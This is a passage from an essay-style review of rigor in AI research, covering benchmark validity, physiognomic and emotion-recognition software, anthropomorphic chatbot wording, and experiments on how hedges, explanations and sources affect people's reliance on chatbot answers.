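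*Interpretative rigor* concerns what researchers claim based on their results. The test may support the claim that the new model makes fewer errors on similar questions, but it doesn't show that a lawyer can stop checking the model's citations.

Olteanu and colleagues present the facets as an aid to discussion, not as fixed criteria, so they won't settle every dispute about the announcement. Two people using the facets could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether refusals are harmless, but they would know that this was what they disagreed about.

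Some researchers will object that sound methods make AI work rigorous enough. Olteanu and colleagues reply that sound methods have not prevented pseudoscientific assumptions or systems that fail at their purpose. Others may feel that questions about values and concepts belong to experts in other fields. Olteanu and colleagues welcome those experts' help, but point out that every researcher has to choose a problem and decide what to measure, and so can't avoid these questions altogether.

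A harder objection is that validity already covers all of this. Social scientists have long asked whether a measurement captures its construct, whether a study supports its conclusions and whether the findings apply elsewhere. The reply is that several facets come before these questions. For example, a benchmark might faithfully measure a construct as its designers defined it, even though other people reject the definition.

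This reply is only partly convincing. Some accounts of validity already include the consequences of using a measurement, as *Rigor in AI* acknowledges, and Liu and colleagues treat a well-grounded definition as part of a valid benchmark. Someone using a broad account of validity would find most of the same problems in the hallucination claim. The six facets add more for judging whether a project was worth doing at all, since a researcher can measure something validly without having a good reason to measure it.

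### Progress without good measurement

In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) of Google DeepMind offers a different account, which divides rigor into three parts. Conceptual rigor is again about clear ideas. Epistemic rigor is about scientific understanding, including whether researchers can reproduce, predict and explain results. Olteanu and colleagues use that term differently. Operational rigor is about building systems that perform reliably.

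Nguyen wants to explain how AI advanced so far while its researchers understood so little, and argues that operational rigor took the place of understanding. A benchmark gives engineers a number to improve, so they can keep whatever raises it without knowing why it works. Nguyen mentions the six facets only in a footnote, as a division oriented toward responsible research practices. They are more useful for judging a particular paper, but they don't explain how the field progressed so quickly despite such poor habits.

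Nguyen is wary of benchmarks. Models may have seen the test items in training. They may also learn shortcuts, as did image classifiers that recognised cows better on grass than on a beach. A small change in the choice of tasks can change how methods rank. Engineers who aim for a score may raise it without improving the ability it was meant to measure.

An outside review suggests that the Montréal group's complaints apply well beyond stereotyping. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring weaknesses in how designers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers. Only about 16 per cent of the benchmarks included statistical tests or uncertainty estimates for comparing models. The average benchmark may well be worse, since the review covered only leading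 conferences.

None of this shows that the models are weak. *Rigor in AI* warns that a high score on a mathematics benchmark may support the claim that a system can solve textbook algebra problems, but not the claim that it reasons like a human expert. That warning about the benchmark was fair, but by late 2026 there was much better evidence of mathematical ability. In December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory from the 1980s. According to Radar Digital's report that month, a team of AI agents did the work with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and a computer checked the main theorems.

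A proof of an open problem avoids many of the difficulties with benchmarks. The answer can't have been in the training data, because nobody had solved the problem, and it doesn't matter whether the problem is a representative sample of mathematics. The proof leaves open how much Pagano contributed and whether the same system would make mistakes in a tax return, but it does show that the system can do advanced mathematics.

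This kind of evidence is available for only some abilities. Nguyen notes that formal checking generally works only where people can state precisely what counts as correct. Mathematicians can do that for a theorem, but nobody has done it for stereotyping. Researchers who want to know whether a model stereotypes people therefore still have to define the term and write better test items than the one about salmon.

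## Can outward signs reveal what a person or a machine is like inside?

Personality, emotion and understanding, like stereotyping, are constructs that nobody can observe directly. People instead guess at them from faces, voices and words, and some companies sell software to do the same. Stark has criticised software used to judge people by their bodies and behaviour. Olteanu, Blodgett and Liao have studied how people judge software by the text it produces.

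### Reading character from bodies

The recruitment company HireVue used software to analyse applicants' faces in video interviews until January 2021, and kept analysing their intonation and behaviour after that. *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence* (Stark and Hutson, 2022) classes such tools as physiognomic AI, which it defines as AI that uses people's physical or behavioural characteristics to infer or rank their body composition, protected status (such as race), perceived character, capabilities or future social outcomes.

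The name comes from physiognomy, the practice of reading character from appearance. The Swiss theologian Johann Kaspar Lavater popularised it in the eighteenth century by collecting and classifying facial features. In 1798 the German physiologist Franz Josef Gall proposed that each mental faculty has its own region of the brain, and that a stronger faculty has a larger region. This became phrenology, the reading of skulls. The statistician Francis Galton later combined photographs of people charged with crimes to look for a typical criminal face, but he did not find one. Stark and Hutson argue that engineers repeat the same step when they apply computer vision to people, because they use a visible body to make claims about something invisible.

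Stark and Hutson make two objections to systems that infer a person's character from outward signs. The first is that the inference has no sound basis, and they write that these systems predict no better than random number generators. The second is that ranking people this way is unjust even if the predictions are right. More data might answer the first objection but not the second. Consent forms and human review, which they compare to giving a phrenologist a supervisor, would not answer the second either. Although Stark had worked in a group named after fairness, accountability and transparency, he and Hutson say that procedural rules for those goals are inadequate here.

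They want American lawmakers to abolish physiognomic AI, and suggest three kinds of law that could help. Consumer protection law could declare it unfair and deceptive in itself, so that regulators would not have to disprove each company's claims. Biometric privacy laws, such as the one in Illinois that lets people sue companies over misuse of their biometric data, could add it to the practices they prohibit. Civil rights law could ban it in hotels, restaurants, theatres and other places open to the public.

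The definition is very broad. Stark and Hutson regard even software that detects whether a photograph contains a face as crudely physiognomic. Read literally, the definition also seems to cover a medical tool that infers a patient's capabilities from how they walk. Stark and Hutson accept that critics will accuse them of lumping harmless technologies in with harmful ones, and reply that many common technologies do rely on physiognomic ideas. That may be true, but a ban this broad would need exceptions.

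### What a photograph can predict

The claim about random number generators is the easiest to test. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) used software to estimate the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) of 96,909 people from their LinkedIn photographs. These people had earned MBAs at leading American business schools between 2000 and 2023. Another research team had trained the software on photographs and survey answers from about 128,000 volunteers.

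The software's makers compared its scores with people's own survey answers and found correlations of 0.14 to 0.36, depending on the trait, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If the scores follow bell curves, then when the software rates one of two people higher on a trait, their survey answers agree with that ranking about 54 to 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Ratings by peers, such as co-workers, do somewhat better, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.41. The software therefore predicts survey answers better than chance, but it would make many mistakes about individual applicants.

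Guenzel and colleagues then tested whether the photo scores predicted careers. They compared the fifth of graduates whose photo traits predicted the highest pay with the fifth whose traits predicted the lowest.

| Difference in first-job pay | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth over bottom fifth, no controls | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| Top fifth over bottom fifth, with controls | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| White over Black graduates | 3.5% | 7.3% |

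The controls included business school, race, age, attractiveness and features of the photograph, such as smiling and glasses. Even with these controls, most of the variation in careers remained unexplained. A data company estimated the pay figures from facts such as job title, employer and location, so they reflect the kinds of jobs people got rather than what each person earned.

None of this shows that the software can detect personality from a face. If recruiters prefer a certain kind of face, people who have it will get better jobs, and software that recognises it will predict pay even if it has nothing to do with character. Race also predicts pay in the same data, but that doesn't show that skin colour reveals ability. An employer who used the software to choose staff would be automating the recruiters' preference, and the next round of data would seem to confirm the software's predictions.

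Guenzel and colleagues do have evidence that the scores are stable, since scores from LinkedIn photographs closely matched scores from student directory photographs taken about eight years earlier on average. The scores also correlated little with grades, so they add information that a transcript lacks. But a stable score could still reflect how others treat a person. They list this as one of three possible links between faces and personality, along with genes and hormones, and leave it to others to find out how much each contributes.

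They also say they do not advocate using the method in hiring. An employer could adjust the software to give equal results across races, they write, but it would still reject some white men because their faces resemble those of less desirable white men. Someone who worked hard to become more conscientious might get no credit, because their face would stay the same. Gizmodo called the study AI phrenology, yet the researchers' ethical worries are close to Stark and Hutson's second objection. The study weakens the pair's first objection but does not make face-based hiring easier to defend.

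*Knowing You at First Glance* (2026) makes a narrower claim that is easier to support. It presents software that predicts "apparent" personality, meaning the impression a face makes on other people. The paper warns that this is not the person's real personality and that nobody should use the predictions for high-stakes decisions. Predicting impressions solves much of the measurement problem, since researchers can ask people for them. But it would not satisfy Stark and Hutson, whose definition includes perceived character.

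### Which theory of emotion?

A further difficulty for emotion software is that psychologists disagree about what an emotion is. In *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021), Stark and Jesse Hoey, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, classified the theories of emotion and the proxy data that developers use, and traced how combinations of the two shape the resulting systems. Stark was at Microsoft in Montréal when they presented an earlier version.

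Developers with different theories of emotion would build different systems to interpret a call-centre worker's scowl at a screen. Basic Emotion Theory, which the psychologist Paul Ekman developed, holds that people everywhere express a few distinct emotions in recognisable ways. A developer who accepts it can film the worker's face and label the scowl as anger. Another developer might treat emotions as points on scales of pleasantness and arousal, and measure arousal by heart rate. That system would detect agitation but could confuse anger with excitement. A third theory is that an emotion depends on how someone interprets a situation, so the system would need to know whether a customer had just been abusive or the worker was trying to read small print.

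Stark and Hutson quote a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and other psychologists, which concluded that nobody can confidently infer anger from a scowl or happiness from a smile, because context and culture make too much difference. More footage of scowls would therefore not settle which developer is right.

In *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, Mohammad (2021) argued that the technology could bring enormous progress, for instance in public health, but could also help governments suppress dissidents. Estimating a population's mood from many messages is a more modest task than deciding whether one employee is angry, because some individual errors may cancel out.

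In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire the features of its Face service that inferred emotional states. It cited the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, the difficulty of generalising across regions and groups of people, and privacy. These reasons resemble Stark's concerns, but that is not evidence that Stark, who had already left the company, influenced the decision.

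European regulators went further in 2021, when two data protection bodies called for a ban on AI that infers emotions, with exceptions for some health uses. The EU's 2024 AI Act is narrower, banning emotion inference in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and permitting it elsewhere under stricter rules than those for most software. Its definition of emotion recognition covers only biometric data, such as faces and voices, so the choice of proxy has legal consequences too. An employer who may not scan workers' faces for anger could still use software that looks for anger in the wording of their emails.

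### Text that seems human

People usually have only a machine's words to judge it by. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that the company's LaMDA language model was a person. LaMDA's output included the sentence "I think I am human at my core."

*A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists the kinds of wording that help make these technologies seem human. Olteanu and Blodgett jointly supervised the project. The team gathered 395 pieces of chatbot output from 50 sources, including news articles and social media posts, in which someone had described a system as human-like or harmful. At least two researchers annotated each piece, and the team kept adding sources until no new types of expression appeared.

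The researchers ended up with 19 types. Some are obvious, such as claims to have emotions or a right to privacy. Meta's assistant once offered an "almost-new portable air conditioning unit that I never ended up using", which implies a body and a home. Others are easy to miss. "I understand your interest" suggests comprehension, and even the word "try" suggests an intention that might fail. They also offer five broader things to look for: signs of internal states, social position, a physical existence, autonomy and skill in communication.

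The list does not show how strongly each type affects people, because the researchers did not test readers' reactions. They chose striking English-language cases and deliberately interpreted "human-like" broadly. They also warn that drawing a line between human and machine language can demean people. For example, if designers treat emotional warmth as the mark of a human being, they imply that people who express little warmth are less human.

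In *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), the same five researchers considered what to do about such wording. They collected possible changes from earlier research and from participants they asked to make chatbot output seem less human by editing it. An editor might delete "happy to help!" or replace "I think" with a plain statement. But researchers know little about which changes work or whether they prevent harm. No edit can remove every human trace from language, because people invented it to talk to one another.

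Removing these traces could also have drawbacks. Robotics researchers have found that human-like robots can be easier to use, because people already know how to deal with other people. A chatbot that never expressed sympathy might be less misleading but also less pleasant for a lonely person.

Some philosophers think the question of machine minds is open. In *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?*, which began as a 2022 talk, David Chalmers judged it somewhat unlikely that the language models of the time were conscious, but argued that people should take seriously the possibility that their successors would be. Engineers could add many of the features those models seemed to lack, such as senses and lasting memory.

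Chalmers gave little weight to what models say about themselves, and his reasoning here supports the Montréal researchers' caution. Developers train language models on vast amounts of text in which people describe their feelings, so a model can produce the sentence "I'm afraid" whether or not it feels anything. Deleting the sentence would not show whether the model is conscious either. Researchers can at least compare a face-reading program's scores with people's accounts of themselves, but they have no agreed answers against which to check a test for machine consciousness.

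### Knowing when to believe an answer

People who use a chatbot for facts face a more practical problem, which is telling from the text whether an answer is correct. Liao has studied this with Sunnie Kim of Princeton University and others. Their goal is *appropriate reliance*, which means that people accept the system's correct answers and reject its wrong ones.

An obvious way for the system to help is to admit doubt. DeVrio and colleagues point out that a phrase such as "not quite sure" may discourage blind trust but also make the system seem more human. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had already tested such phrases on 404 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI help. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. One of these groups saw answers that never expressed doubt. For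 another, half the answers began with words like "I'm not sure, but", and for the last, half used impersonal wording like "It's not clear, but".

People who saw the first-person doubts agreed with the system less often and got more questions right than people who saw no doubts. Further analysis suggested that they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. The impersonal wording had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The two wordings might not differ reliably from each other, so this doesn't prove that "I" works better.

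The doubts also appeared on both right and wrong answers, so participants could not use them to tell which answers to reject. The doubts may have helped by prompting people to check, since participants could consult any source. A real system could do better if it hedged mainly when it was likely to be wrong, but studies had found that expressions of confidence by language models of that period were unreliable.

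The next experiment, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), looked at the rest of the answer. The researchers first watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine thought its explanations were at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. But an explanation can support an answer without describing the process that produced it.

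The researchers then gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, with prepared answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither, and every participant saw all the combinations. The last column below averages participants' accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
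|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree with its right answers and less likely to agree with its wrong ones. Without explanations or sources, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

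Without sources, participants found explanations of wrong answers just as convincing as explanations of right ones, rating the justification 5.51 and 5.52 out of 7. With sources, they rated it modestly lower for wrong answers (5.44) than for right ones (5.99).

People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, but they still usually accepted it. In one case Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3 per cent of the time when they were consistent. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, all by accident, so the difference may partly reflect the questions.

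The benefit of sources also has limits. All the links were real and relevant, which is not always true of the links chatbots give. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked one. When Theta was wrong and sources were available, people who clicked got 37.0 per cent of the questions right, compared with 24.2 per cent for the rest. But participants chose whether to click, so the more careful ones may have done better anyway.

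Theta was also far less accurate than good models were, even in 2024, and this affects which design is best. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 90 per cent of the time, they would answer about 74 per cent of questions correctly with both explanations and sources, and 69 per cent with sources alone. They would get 90 per cent by always agreeing with the system, but they would catch none of its mistakes.
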